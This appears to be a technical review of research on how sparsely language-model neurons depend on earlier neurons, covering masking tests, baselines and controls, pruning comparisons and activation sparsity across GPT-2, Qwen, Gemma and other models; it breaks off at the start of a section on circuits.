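For p = 0.05, t is 1.96 and φ(t) is 0.0584, which gives a share of 0.05 + 0.23 = 0.28. The correlation between the true and the masked pre-activation is the square root of this share. The AUROC figures in the table also assume that pre-activations are normally distributed and that the neuron is active on 5% of tokens.

| Retained share | Variance held by the top-ranked sources | Correlation | AUROC | Correlation with a random list | AUROC with a random list |
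|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 72% | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 10% | 44% | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| 5% | 28% | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| 1% | 8% | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.56 |

The same effect is useful in engineering. *On Biased Compression for Distributed Learning* (2020) studies how to shorten the lists of numbers that computers exchange when they train a model together. For lists of 10,000 independent, normally distributed numbers, sending only the largest loses much less information than sending a random selection of the same size.

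Much of the apparent sparsity therefore comes from selection. At 25%, the baseline AUROC is already 0.96, so a high score there is weak evidence for the hypothesis.

The 5% result is stronger. An AUROC of 0.9 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71, so the top 5% of sources account for about half of the variance, compared with 28% in the baseline. Under the baseline's assumptions, it would take 12% or 13% of the sources to account for that much. The dependencies of real neurons therefore seem roughly two and a half times as concentrated as the baseline's, and more so in layers that scored well above 0.9. This difference is much smaller than the contrast between 5% and 100% suggests.

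We should expect chosen lists to score much higher than random ones whether or not the dependencies are selective. In the baseline, where no neuron has learned to favour any source, the top quarter of the sources gives an AUROC of 0.96 and a random quarter gives 0.79. This weakens Knittel and Pfister's argument that the low scores of random lists are evidence of selective dependencies.

One way real models differ from the baseline is that some sources vary more than others, which could raise the AUROC. If a tenth of the sources have standard deviations three times as large as the rest, and the alignments are still random, the top 5% of sources hold 48% of the variance and the AUROC is 0.89. This moderate unevenness would account for nearly all of the difference between the baseline AUROC and 0.9.

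There is some evidence against this kind of unevenness in three of the models. In the example, ranking by alignment alone would still capture only 28% of the variance, clearly less than ranking by the full score. But in GPT-2 small, large and XL, the two rankings performed almost equally well. The gap was larger in GPT-2 medium and Qwen2.5-0.5B, so the equal-activity baseline is probably too low for those two models.

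Differences in the lengths of the sources' output vectors would also raise the baseline. A source with a long output vector tends to have larger alignments with every neuron, whatever the neuron has learned. Comparing the two rankings cannot reveal this effect, because both use the alignments.

The embeddings could also raise the AUROC, since the test always keeps them. If they accounted for 30% of the variance of a neuron's pre-activation, and the rest followed the baseline, the embeddings and the top 5% of sources would together account for 50% of the variance. That is enough for an AUROC of about 0.9.

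In the middle layers, the embeddings probably contribute less than this. If they held 30% and the random lists included them, a random quarter of the sources would give an AUROC of about 0.89, higher than Knittel and Pfister found in any model. In the early layers, the embeddings could contribute much more. Masking every source and keeping only the embeddings would show how much, and would be easy to add to the test.

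### The missing control

Running the same test on neurons with random input weights would give a better baseline than this arithmetic. For each target neuron, one would replace w with a random vector of the same length, rank the sources again, keep the top 5%, and measure the correlation. The sources would keep their real activations and output vectors, so the control would include the effects of uneven activity, unequal output vectors, the embeddings, and correlations between sources. If trained neurons still did better, the difference would have to come from their learned input weights.

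The control needs no training and can reuse the recorded activations. For the AUROC, one would have to choose the threshold so that each random neuron is active on as many tokens as the trained neuron it replaces.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research should use such controls routinely. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The paper describes a similar result for BERT, an early language model. Even when BERT's weights were entirely random, a simple classifier could use its activations on 300 sentences from film reviews to predict with nontrivial accuracy whether a review was positive.

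One control the paper recommends is randomly rotating the residual stream at the layer under study. In the masking test, rotating the stream before a feedforward block would be equivalent to rotating all the neurons' input weights together. Each neuron would read a random direction, but the angles between the neurons' directions would stay the same. The paper notes that twenty random draws are enough to show that a result is significant at the usual 5% level.

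Randomising the whole model would also test whether training creates sparse dependencies at all. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) shows that the method of randomising matters. Heap and colleagues replaced every weight matrix in the Pythia language models with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the original. On several measures, these randomised models resembled the trained ones more closely than the original Pythia models did at the start of training. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because their procedure preserved the size of the weights.

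The study examined sparse autoencoders, which are separate models that learn to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features. Researchers often judge these features by having a language model describe each one, then testing how well the description predicts where the feature is active. In many settings, features from models with random weights scored about as well as features from trained models. High scores on this test therefore did not show that the features reflected anything the model had learned.

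Sparse dependencies between neurons could turn out the same way, but a related measure passed a test of this kind. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained one sparse autoencoder on the inputs of a feedforward block and another on its outputs, then measured how much each output feature responds to a small change in each input feature. Fewer of these responses were large in trained Pythia models than in the same models with re-initialised weights.

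The difference was larger when the autoencoders' training rewarded sparse connections, but it was present without that reward. This suggests that training a language model makes some of its computations sparser. But the result concerns learned features on either side of a single block, so we can infer little from it about how neurons depend on other neurons many layers earlier.

### Which layers the sources come from

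Knittel and Pfister also examined which layers the retained sources come from. They kept 15% of each neuron's sources and calculated what fraction of every earlier layer's neurons and attention dimensions were among them. If selection did not depend on the layer, about 15% of each layer's sources would be kept.

The layers just before a target neuron typically supplied a disproportionate number of its top-ranked sources. Some layers also supplied many sources to neurons throughout the rest of the model. In GPT-2, such layers were more common in the upper half, while sources in the lower half mostly appeared on the lists of nearby neurons. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, attention dimensions made up more of the lists, especially in the early and middle layers. The exact counts for attention depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates for each head.

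The preference for nearby layers may partly reflect the size of the vectors that each layer writes. In GPT-2 XL, the norm of the residual stream grows by about 4.5% per layer, or about eightfold over 48 layers. This growth requires later blocks to write larger vectors than earlier ones. The relevance score increases with the square of a contribution's size, so even a neuron with random input weights would tend to have more of its top-ranked sources in nearby layers. Running the random-weight control here would show how much of the preference comes from training.

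In GPT-2 medium, GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5-0.5B, almost none of the first attention block's dimensions were among the top-ranked sources of neurons in later layers. The block may still influence those neurons through the first feedforward block, or through contributions that are roughly the same on every token, which the score largely ignores. The figures also count sources without weighting them, so a layer with few selected sources could still account for much of a neuron's variance.

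### What the test can establish

The masking test can show that a list of sources is sufficient, but not that it is necessary. One could test for necessity by masking the listed sources and keeping all the others.

If contributions are independent and the top 5% of sources hold half of the variance, the remaining 95% hold the other half. Keeping only the remaining 95% would do just as well, giving the same correlation of 0.71. A list therefore has to hold well over half of the variance before it is reasonable to say that the neuron depends mainly on it.

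Redundant sources make it harder to show that any one source is necessary. Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons that seemed to duplicate one another, including 105 that respond to the start of a text. If a target neuron takes input from ten near-duplicates, any five of them would preserve most of the pattern, and small differences in the scores would decide which five were kept. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls such cases overdetermined, because several sets of components are each enough to produce the same result. It recommends reporting the whole range of explanations that fit equally well. For a neuron, this would mean showing which sources could replace one another.

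The list sizes are upper bounds on the number of sources needed only at the fidelity that Knittel and Pfister measured. A list that gives an AUROC of 0.9 puts no upper bound on the number needed for 0.99.

The bounds also apply only to the models and text that Knittel and Pfister used. Their largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, and they say that larger and instruction-tuned models still need testing. Different text could change both the rankings and the scores. For example, a neuron that responds to website navigation bars would rarely be strongly active on MiniPile, because Kaddour removed clusters of such pages. Its top-ranked sources would mostly reflect its weaker variation on other text, and could leave out the sources that make it respond to navigation bars.

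## Applying the masks to every neuron in the model at once

In the single-neuron test, the sources on a neuron's list keep their true activations. If every neuron used only the sources on its short list, each would pass a slightly wrong activation to later neurons, which would add errors of their own. Knittel and Pfister therefore also masked every feedforward neuron at once and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text.

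Small errors can compound across the layers of a deep model. If each layer preserved 99% of the signal it received, 89% would remain after the 12 layers of GPT-2 small and 62% after the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL.

Real layers are less uniform than this. Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*, added random noise to the output of one layer of LLaMA-2-7B at a time and tracked it through the later layers. The noise was 1% of the size of the layer's output, about as large as the error that pruning causes. Later layers usually amplified noise that entered early in the model but partly removed noise that entered in the middle or near the end. Noise a hundred times smaller grew with depth wherever it entered. Jing and colleagues conclude that the total error in a pruned model grows with depth because many partly corrected errors add up.

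### Perplexity and the three selection rules

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text. If the model gives the N tokens that actually come next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p_i)

Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the tokens in a text. If a model gives four successive tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed models in finance, notes that perplexity is a popular quick check because it requires no labelled answers.

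Knittel and Pfister measured perplexity on MiniPile test documents while reducing the retained share step by step. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, they masked the inputs to both branches of each gated neuron.

The whole-model experiment compared three of the rules from the single-neuron test: the relevance score, activity variance alone, and random choice. The variance rule ignores the target neuron, so it amounts to pruning the least variable neurons and attention dimensions.

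### Where targeted selection stops helping

With the relevance score, perplexity barely changed at moderate retained shares. As the retained share fell further, perplexity rose faster and the score's advantage over the activity rule shrank. Knittel and Pfister consider the shrinking advantage more informative than the rise in perplexity, since some rise is inevitable when every neuron receives slightly wrong inputs. The advantage shrank between retained shares of 10% and 5% for GPT-2 small and medium, around 15% for GPT-2 large and XL, and between 25% and 15% for Qwen2.5-0.5B.

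These figures mark where two curves approach each other, so they depend on both rules. If the activity rule works better in one model than in another, the curves will meet at a higher retained share in that model, even if the relevance score works equally well in both. A model's perplexity may already have risen considerably by that point, so the figures don't mark where the model stops working.

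Random masking did visible harm at much lower masking rates than masking by relevance score. Masking a random 25% of each neuron's sources noticeably worsened perplexity, while masking the 25% with the lowest relevance scores hardly affected it. As in the single-neuron test, selection alone could produce much of this gap. In the baseline with equally variable sources and random alignments, the top-ranked 75% of sources account for 99% of a neuron's variance, compared with 75% for a random selection of the same size.

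### Larger models needed longer lists

The retained share of sources rose as models grew, whereas it would have fallen if each neuron depended on a roughly fixed number of sources. For a neuron in the last layer, 5% to 10% of the sources is 2,150 to 4,301 in GPT-2 small, and 15% is 56,640 in GPT-2 XL. This appears to count against the idea that a few sources also determine each neuron in large models.

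Accumulated error could produce the same pattern. GPT-2 XL has four times as many layers as GPT-2 small, so each layer must be more accurate for the whole model to do equally well. In the 99% example, every layer of GPT-2 XL would have to preserve about 99.75% of the signal to match the 89% that GPT-2 small preserves. The single-neuron results fit this explanation, because keeping 10% of the sources gave strong correlations in all the GPT-2 models, including the largest.

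Qwen2.5-0.5B needed a much larger retained share than GPT-2 medium, although both have 24 layers, so depth cannot explain the difference. Qwen's gated neurons are one likely reason. If the gate and the linear reading were independent signals that averaged zero, and masking left each with a correlation of 0.9 with its true value, their product would have a correlation of only 0.81 with its true value. Real gates do not average zero, and the gate and the linear reading share sources, so the loss may be smaller or larger. Qwen's middle layers also did worse than the rest in the single-neuron test, where errors could not accumulate.

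Using the same percentage in every layer may also have made the test harder than necessary. In GPT-2 small, 10% is 77 sources for a first-layer neuron, 461 for a second-layer neuron and 4,301 for one in the last layer. Early layers therefore get the shortest lists, and Jing and colleagues found that errors tend to grow there. *Determining Layer-wise Sparsity for Large Language Models Through a Theoretical Perspective* (2025) recommends removing fewer weights from early layers for this reason. The first layer may need less protection, since the embeddings largely determine its neurons' activations, but the concern about growing errors still applies to the layers just after it.

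Masking one feedforward block at a time would help to separate these explanations, because no masked neuron would receive error from another. If GPT-2 XL still needed a larger share than GPT-2 small, accumulated error could not be the reason.

### The sparse graph can be larger than the model

Even if each neuron keeps only a short list of sources, the graph of the whole model can still be large. Knittel and Pfister do not count its connections, but the number follows from the models' dimensions. In the table below, an edge is a pair of one source neuron and one target neuron. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the two branches of a neuron count separately. The last column shows how many edges remain at the retained shares where targeted selection lost its advantage.

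| Model | Possible edges | Feedforward weights | Share at which edges equal weights | Edges where targeted selection lost its advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 807 million | 57 million | 7.0% | 40–81 million |
| GPT-2 medium | 5.9 billion | 201 million | 3.4% | 294–589 million |
| GPT-2 large | 20.9 billion | 472 million | 2.3% | 3.1 billion |
| GPT-2 XL | 58.2 billion | 983 million | 1.7% | 8.7 billion |
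| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 15.7 billion | 314 million | 2.0% | 2.4–3.9 billion |

With 10% of the sources kept, the graph for GPT-2 small has about 81 million edges, more than the 57 million weights in its feedforward blocks. For GPT-2 XL at 15%, the graph has almost nine times as many edges as the model has feedforward weights. Each edge also needs a label identifying its source, while weights in a dense matrix do not. Keeping 1% in GPT-2 small would leave only 8 million edges, but 1% is well below the range in which targeted selection still helped.

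The edges outnumber the weights because each edge is a product of weights, and a neuron's output vector is reused in its alignment with every later neuron. In GPT-2 small, two adjacent feedforward blocks have 9.4 million pairs of neurons between them, but the vectors that determine their alignments contain only 4.7 million numbers. In a GPT-2 model with L layers, the number of possible edges per feedforward weight is (5L − 3)/4, so the graph gets larger relative to the weights as the model gets deeper.

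*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* reports a similar expansion for learned features. Multiplying out the weights of a one-layer Transformer turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect on the output raised the average prediction loss by only 0.01, or about 1% in perplexity. Removing 85% raised the loss by 0.1 and still left about 50 million connections, 17 times the number of parameters.

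A sparse graph therefore may not be a shorter description of a model or take less computation to run. Unless the computation skips inactive sources, adding up 81 million contributions for each token takes more multiplications than running the original feedforward blocks. The graph may still be easier to read, since someone studying a single neuron needs only that neuron's list.

### How this differs from weight pruning

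One-shot weight pruning methods use a small sample of text to choose which weights to set to zero, and do not retrain the model afterwards. Wanda, a widely used one-shot method, multiplies each weight's size by the typical size of its input activation and removes the weights with the smallest products. The relevance score also combines the strength of a connection with the activity passing through it, but it applies to whole paths from one neuron to another. Two other one-shot methods, SparseGPT and ALPS, also adjust the remaining weights to compensate for the removed ones.

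*Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on LLaMA-2-7B, which has a perplexity of 5.47 on Wikipedia text before pruning. The last column shows the paper's own method, ETAPS, which removes weights in stages and trains the model between stages.

| Weights removed | Wanda | SparseGPT | ALPS | ETAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.92 | 7.00 | 6.85 | 6.66 |
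| 60% | 10.79 | 10.20 | 9.28 | 7.69 |
| 70% | 77.08 | 27.77 | 18.88 | 10.99 |
| 80% | 2,226 | 119.4 | 48.20 | 14.17 |
| 90% | 6,477 | 1,369 | 232.2 | 20.98 |

One-shot pruning works fairly well for removing up to about half of the weights, then fails quickly. Many more weights can be removed if the model can adapt. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that removing 95% of the weights from the same model gave a perplexity of 5,619 with SparseGPT but 13.48 with gradual pruning and training. Knittel and Pfister did not let their models adapt to the masks, so one-shot pruning is the closer comparison.

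In *OPTIMA*, Mozaffari, Kushnir and colleagues (2025) pruned Qwen2.5-0.5B, one of the models that Knittel and Pfister masked. Removing half of its weights raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 13.1 to between 19.5 and 24.0, depending on the method. The perplexity of the 14-billion-parameter version rose only from 5.3 to about 7.2. Larger models often tolerate pruning better, but not always. In *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025), removing 60% of the weights with SparseGPT gave a perplexity of 13 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct and 118 for the 14-billion-parameter one.

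Removing one input weight from a neuron changes its alignment with every source that writes to that coordinate, whereas masking one edge changes nothing else in the neuron's input. Knittel and Pfister also kept all the weights when computing the remaining edges. The percentages of edges and weights removed are therefore not directly comparable, and they don't show that Qwen2.5-0.5B can lose 75% of its edges but not 50% of its weights.

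Sparse dependencies do not require zero weights, as the toy network showed, and a rotation can remove the zeros without changing the dependencies. Suppose a source writes (1, 0) to a stream with two coordinates and a neuron has the input weights (1, 0). Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees turns each into (0.71, 0.71). Their dot product is still 1, so the neuron depends on the source as before, but neither vector contains a zero. The same holds for a whole model because the weights around the residual stream can absorb any rotation, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Rotating the stream leaves the graph of neurons unchanged but can make the weights much easier or harder to prune. *DenoiseRotator* (2025) therefore rotates a model before pruning it.

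Conversely, prunable weights do not make dependencies sparse. If we set a random 90% of the entries to zero in every output vector and every set of input weights in GPT-2 small, a source and a neuron would still both have nonzero entries in about 8 of the 768 coordinates on average. Only about one pair in 2,250 would lose its connection entirely. Many of the remaining connections might be weak, but we could not tell from the zeros alone which sources matter.

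Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, studied a related question in image classifiers. He removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a vision Transformer, retrained it, and looked for the smallest set of components that reproduced its decisions about each of 100 classes. In the original model, these sets averaged 15.0% of the components. After pruning with Wanda, they were 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger. Zhang counted the components behind a decision rather than the sources of a neuron, but his result is further evidence that removing weights need not simplify a model's computation.

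### What perplexity can hide

Perplexity is an average over tokens, so it can stay the same while individual predictions change. If a model gives two successive correct tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, its perplexity is 2. If masking changes the probabilities to 1 and 0.25, the perplexity is still 2, although the first prediction has improved and the second has worsened. Knittel and Pfister acknowledge that perplexity may conceal changes on specific tasks or inputs.

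Research on pruning shows how large such changes can be. *Compressing LLMs* (2023) found that the perplexity of three chat models barely changed until pruning had removed 45% to 60% of their weights. On tasks that require factual knowledge, however, performance fell significantly with only 25% to 30% removed, according to the summary in *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026). Mozaffari and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-0.5B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question, on which guessing would score 25%. The model answered 47% of the questions correctly before pruning and between 26% and 31% after losing half of its weights.

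Multiple-choice scores can be misleading too. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found that heavily pruned models often still picked the right answer from a list but could no longer produce it without the options. Perplexity has a similar limitation because it is measured with the real preceding text as input at every step. When a model writes its own text, any wrong token becomes part of the input for the next.

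Comparing the masked model's predictions with the original's would be a stricter test than measuring how well the masked model predicts text. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) proposes counting "flips", answers that change from right to wrong or the reverse, and measuring the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions. This divergence is zero only if both models give every possible next token the same probability, so an improvement on one token cannot cancel a loss on another. Computing it for the masked models would use the same text and require no labelled answers.

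## How many sources are active on a given token

A neuron's list of sources covers all text, so it includes many neurons that matter only occasionally. Most of them are inactive on any one token. Knittel and Pfister give the example of a neuron that depends on 10% of the earlier neurons in a model where 5% of neurons are active at a time. Only about 0.5% of the earlier neurons then contribute meaningfully on a given token.

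A neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 small comes after 33,792 other feedforward neurons. If it depends on a tenth of them, and 5% of those are active on a given token, it has 3,379 feedforward sources, of which about 169 are active. It also comes after 9,216 attention dimensions. Each of these is a weighted average with no nonlinearity to hold it near zero, so it may well vary on every token. If the neuron depends on a tenth of these too, they add 922 active sources, for a total of about 1,100 per token.

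The smaller number, the count of sources active on a given token, is the relevant one for explaining why a neuron was active on that token. Describing the neuron in general still requires the full list of sources, because a different subset is active on each token.

### When the percentages multiply

The share of sources that are both listed and active is

P(listed and active) = P(listed) × P(active, given listed)

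Multiplying 10% by 5% assumes that listed sources are active as often as any others. This is unlikely, because the relevance score ranks frequently active sources higher. If a source has activation h on a fraction q of tokens and 0 on the rest, its variance is h²q(1 − q), which increases with q when q is below 1/2.

Suppose half of the neurons are active on 1% of tokens and the other half on 9%, so that the average is 5%. If all neurons are equally strong when active and their alignments are random, nearly all of the top 10% will come from the more active half. The share acting on the target is then about 0.9%, almost double the 0.5% obtained by multiplying 10% by the average of 5%.

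Real neurons do differ in this way. In *SelectInfer*, Kabakibo, Schniedermeyer and colleagues (2026) ranked the neurons of Llama 3.2 3B by their total activation on question answering, summarisation and translation. The top 40% for one task shared 68% to 72% of its members with the top 40% for another, whereas random selections of the same size would share about 40%. The paper also reports an overlap of 24% to 26% for what looks like much the same comparison, so the exact figure is doubtful.

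Independence also fails on the tokens of most interest, those on which the target neuron is active. The neuron becomes active because an unusually large number of the sources that raise its pre-activation are active together. Even if 0.5% were right as an average over all tokens, it would probably be too low for these.

### Dropping the weak activations

Knittel and Pfister tested the combined effect in the middle layer of each model. They set every activation below the 85th percentile of its layer to the average value of a non-firing neuron, applied the usual lists of sources, and compared the result with the target's true activation. They then repeated the test with the 95th percentile. The AUROC curves nearly coincided with those from the lists alone.

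This outcome depends on how activations are distributed. If each source's activation followed a normal distribution, keeping only its top 5% of values and replacing the rest with their average would preserve about 23% of its variance. If the sources were also independent, the AUROC of a list that had reached 0.9 would drop to about 0.7. The same replacement would lose nothing for a source that is fully on for 5% of tokens and off otherwise. The curves nearly coincide, which is good evidence that the signal a neuron receives from its sources comes mostly from strong activations.

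Ranking sources by activity alone worked much worse than ranking them by the full score. This is evidence against another possible explanation of the result, that the same few neurons were always in the top 5% of their layer, because activity alone would then have worked almost as well.

Knittel and Pfister conclude that substantially fewer sources are both active and influential than are listed. The test supports this conclusion but does not measure the number. One could measure it from the recorded activations alone by counting the listed sources above the threshold for each target and token. This would also remove the need to assume independence.

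For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the number of sources counted as active depends heavily on how signs are treated. A gated neuron can have large negative activations, which a percentile cutoff over signed values would discard along with the weak ones.

### Lazy neurons

The idea that few neurons are active at once is older than the dependency hypothesis. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You et al., 2023; first released in 2022) studied Transformers with ReLU neurons, which output exactly zero when inactive, so sparsity can be measured by counting nonzero activations. In T5-Base, a language model with 3,072 neurons per feedforward block, only 3.0% of activations were nonzero on average, or about 92 per block. Before training, the figure was about 50%, as expected from random weights that produce positive and negative pre-activations equally often.

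Different neurons were active on different tokens. In the first block, a few neurons were active on about half of tokens and 93.5% were active on less than a tenth, but none was always inactive. By contrast, *Neurons in Large Language Models*, a study of Meta's OPT models, which also use ReLU, found that in some early layers of the much larger 66-billion-parameter version, more than 70% of neurons never activated on a large and varied collection of text. Dead neurons make dependencies look sparse for a trivial reason. If 70% of a layer's neurons never activate, keeping the other 30% perfectly preserves the layer's contribution to any later neuron.

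Li and colleagues also trained image classifiers on random labels, and fewer than 10% of neurons in each layer were active. Sparsity appeared with random images as well. They suggest that it comes from training dynamics, since the gradient tends to push activations down at the start of training. Activation sparsity on its own is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a meaningful division of labour among its neurons.

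Wider T5 models had a lower percentage of active neurons but a higher count. Later work found the same pattern in much larger models.

### Skipping inactive neurons

When a neuron's activation is zero, the model can skip multiplying it by the neuron's output vector. Li and colleagues built the Top-k Transformer, which keeps only the k largest activations in each block, both during and after training. With a reasonable k it matched the ordinary model's quality, and a large version ran faster when producing text for a single user. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) applies a top-k rule to make neurons easier to interpret. Its neurons scored 0.866 on an automated interpretability test, 43% above those of a dense model with the same loss.

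The saving is limited because it is usually unclear whether an activation is negligible until the model has computed it. Knittel and Pfister mention methods that predict which neurons will be active, and others that regroup neurons into blocks and run only some of them.

Kabakibo and colleagues compute 40% of the neurons in most layers, with 30% selected in advance for the task and 10% chosen for each prompt. On a small computer with 8 GB of memory, Llama 3.2 3B produced about 11 tokens per second, 1.53 times as many as a version compressed to 4 bits per weight and more than 13 times as many as one that read weights from disk. Part of the gain comes from loading only 70% of the neurons, which lets the model fit in memory. Quality varied, and on one question-answering test Qwen2.5-3B got 24% of answers exactly right with this method, compared with 33% with an earlier method that keeps the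 whole model in memory.

Dependency lists add less to the savings from skipping inactive neurons than the percentages suggest. With 10% lists, GPT-2 small has about 62 million edges between pairs of neurons and 18 million from attention dimensions to neurons. If 5% of neurons are active, skipping the others leaves about 21.5 million multiplications per token. The original feedforward blocks need 57 million, but would need only about 30 million if they also skipped the output vectors of inactive neurons. They would also read their weights in long unbroken runs, which hardware handles much better than millions of scattered edges.

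### Why gated neurons need a different measure

Counting zeros stopped being useful when models adopted gated neurons. Unlike ReLU, Swish gives zero only at an input of zero, so a gated activation is exactly zero only if the gate or the linear reading is zero. Llama 3.1 uses Swish in its gates and Gemma 2 uses GELU (*Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, 2026). The same reasoning applies to GELU.

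*Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers* (2026) reports that, in a model with both squared ReLU and SwiGLU neurons, 85.7% of the squared ReLU activations were exactly zero, compared with about 0.00000118% of the SwiGLU activations.

Small activations may still be dispensable, so the practical measure is the smallest share of activations a model can keep without its prediction loss rising by more than a chosen limit. To find it, the activations on each token are ranked by absolute size and the weakest are set to zero. The loss here is the logarithm of perplexity. The share depends on the limit, so a percentage means little without it. The results below are from the same paper, for an ordinary SwiGLU model with a loss of 2.637.

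| Activations dropped | Rise in loss | Multiplications saved in the experts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.0001 | 6.7% |
| 50% | 0.0036 | 16.7% |
| 70% | 0.025 | 23.3% |
| 80% | 0.069 | 26.7% |

By this standard, half of the model's neurons were inactive on a given token and could be dropped with almost no loss in performance, although hardly any had an activation of zero. The savings are only a third of the share dropped, because two of a gated neuron's three sets of weights are needed to compute its activation.

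The ranking has to use absolute size because negative activations can carry the signal, and a rule that kept the highest signed values would discard them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B whose gate is open only when its activation is negative. The neuron promotes the token "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about who wrote a Gospel and the other about a password-cracking program.

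### The strongest 320 of 4,096

The best-known measurement of this kind comes from *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire. It stud

ies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such models divide each feedforward block into many smaller blocks, called experts, and a router selects a few for each token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also has a shared expert that runs on every token.

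The selected experts contain 4,096 neurons per layer. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 on each token, set the remaining 92.2% to zero, and left the shared expert unchanged. The loss rose by 2.9%, which would raise perplexity by about 6% for a model with a loss of 2.

They also looked at single neurons across tokens and found that a neuron has most of its downstream influence when its activation is above its own 97th percentile or below its 3rd. This happens on 6% of tokens, close to the 7.8% of neurons retained on each token. This fits Knittel and Pfister's result with weak activations, but in a far larger model and with loss instead of AUROC as the measure. But the experiment removes an activation for every later component at once, so it doesn't show how many of the 320 any one neuron depends on.

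Average loss rises only slightly, but there appears to be some damage to reasoning, which Tigges and colleagues describe restoring with "double-negative" activations. In a SwiGLU neuron, two negatives occur when the gate's input and the linear reading are both below zero. The resulting activation is positive but usually small, because Swish never falls below about −0.28, so a rule that keeps only the strongest activations will tend to remove it. If reasoning relies on such activations, a count of strong activations leaves out some of what the model uses.

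### Share and number in 23 models

One model cannot show how sparsity changes with size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a forum post by inneratom-ai (28 November 2026), extended the experiment to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen are dense and six are mixture-of-experts models. The title responds to Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues that a network's own neurons are legible. The post is the first from its account on the forum, and it is so new that other researchers have had little time to check it.

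inneratom-ai fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed to stay within it. The share fell with size in all four dense families, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Google's Gemma 3. The number rose in all four.

| Family | Sizes | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
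| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The two trends are compatible because the total number of neurons grows faster than the share needed shrinks. The largest Gemma 3 has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, while the share needed falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, so the number needed rises about 20-fold. Some of this growth is due to depth. The smallest Gemma 3 has 18 layers and the largest has 62, so the number needed per layer rises only about sixfold, from roughly 780 to 4,600.

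A fixed percentage increase in loss is also a stricter limit for a better model. A 2.9% rise is 0.087 for a small model with a loss of 3, but 0.058 for a large one with a loss of 2. The stricter limit exaggerates the growth in neurons needed, but probably not by much. In *Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers*, tightening the limit from 0.069 to 0.041 increased the share needed only from 20% to 25%, which is much smaller than a twentyfold rise.

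inneratom-ai obtained higher percentages for Goodfire's model by counting the shared expert. Under the original rule, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, which implies a shared expert of roughly 512 neurons, since 320 + 512 is 18% of 4,608. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers the share to 12%, or about 550 neurons per layer. This is still well below any share reported for Gemma 3, but the router has already excluded most of the model's neurons before the count.

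The router may also make individual neurons look more selective than they are. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee) found that neurons in experts respond to fewer unrelated things than neurons in dense models, and that the gap widens as the router selects fewer experts. A post by inneratom-ai measured selectivity by how few distinct tokens a neuron's strongest activations fall on. In two models with experts, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made neurons look almost as selective as the router did. The post does not extend this check to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

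Larger models have a smaller share of their neurons active on a given token, so skipping the inactive ones saves a larger fraction of the computation. But they have more active neurons in total, which makes the computation harder to interpret, because someone has to examine the neurons one at a time. In the largest Gemma 3 model, the 286,000 active neurons are a small part of the 1.3 million total but far too many to inspect.

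A neuron's active sources may also grow in number with model size while making up a smaller share of the earlier neurons. Nobody has published dependency lists for Gemma 3, but assume that a last-layer neuron depends on 10% of the earlier neurons and that these are active as often as the rest. About 1,300 active neurons, or 3.8% of the earlier ones, would then act on it on each token in the smallest model, compared with about 28,000, or 2.2%, in the largest.

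## Circuits and recurring groups of neurons behind particular predictions

A neuron's list of sources has to include those that matter on any text. Researchers who study circuits start from one behaviour, such as choosing between "is" and "are", and look for the neurons that account for it. These circuits often contain a few hundred neurons or fewer, while the dependency list for a single neuron can have thousands of entries.

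### Scoring a circuit

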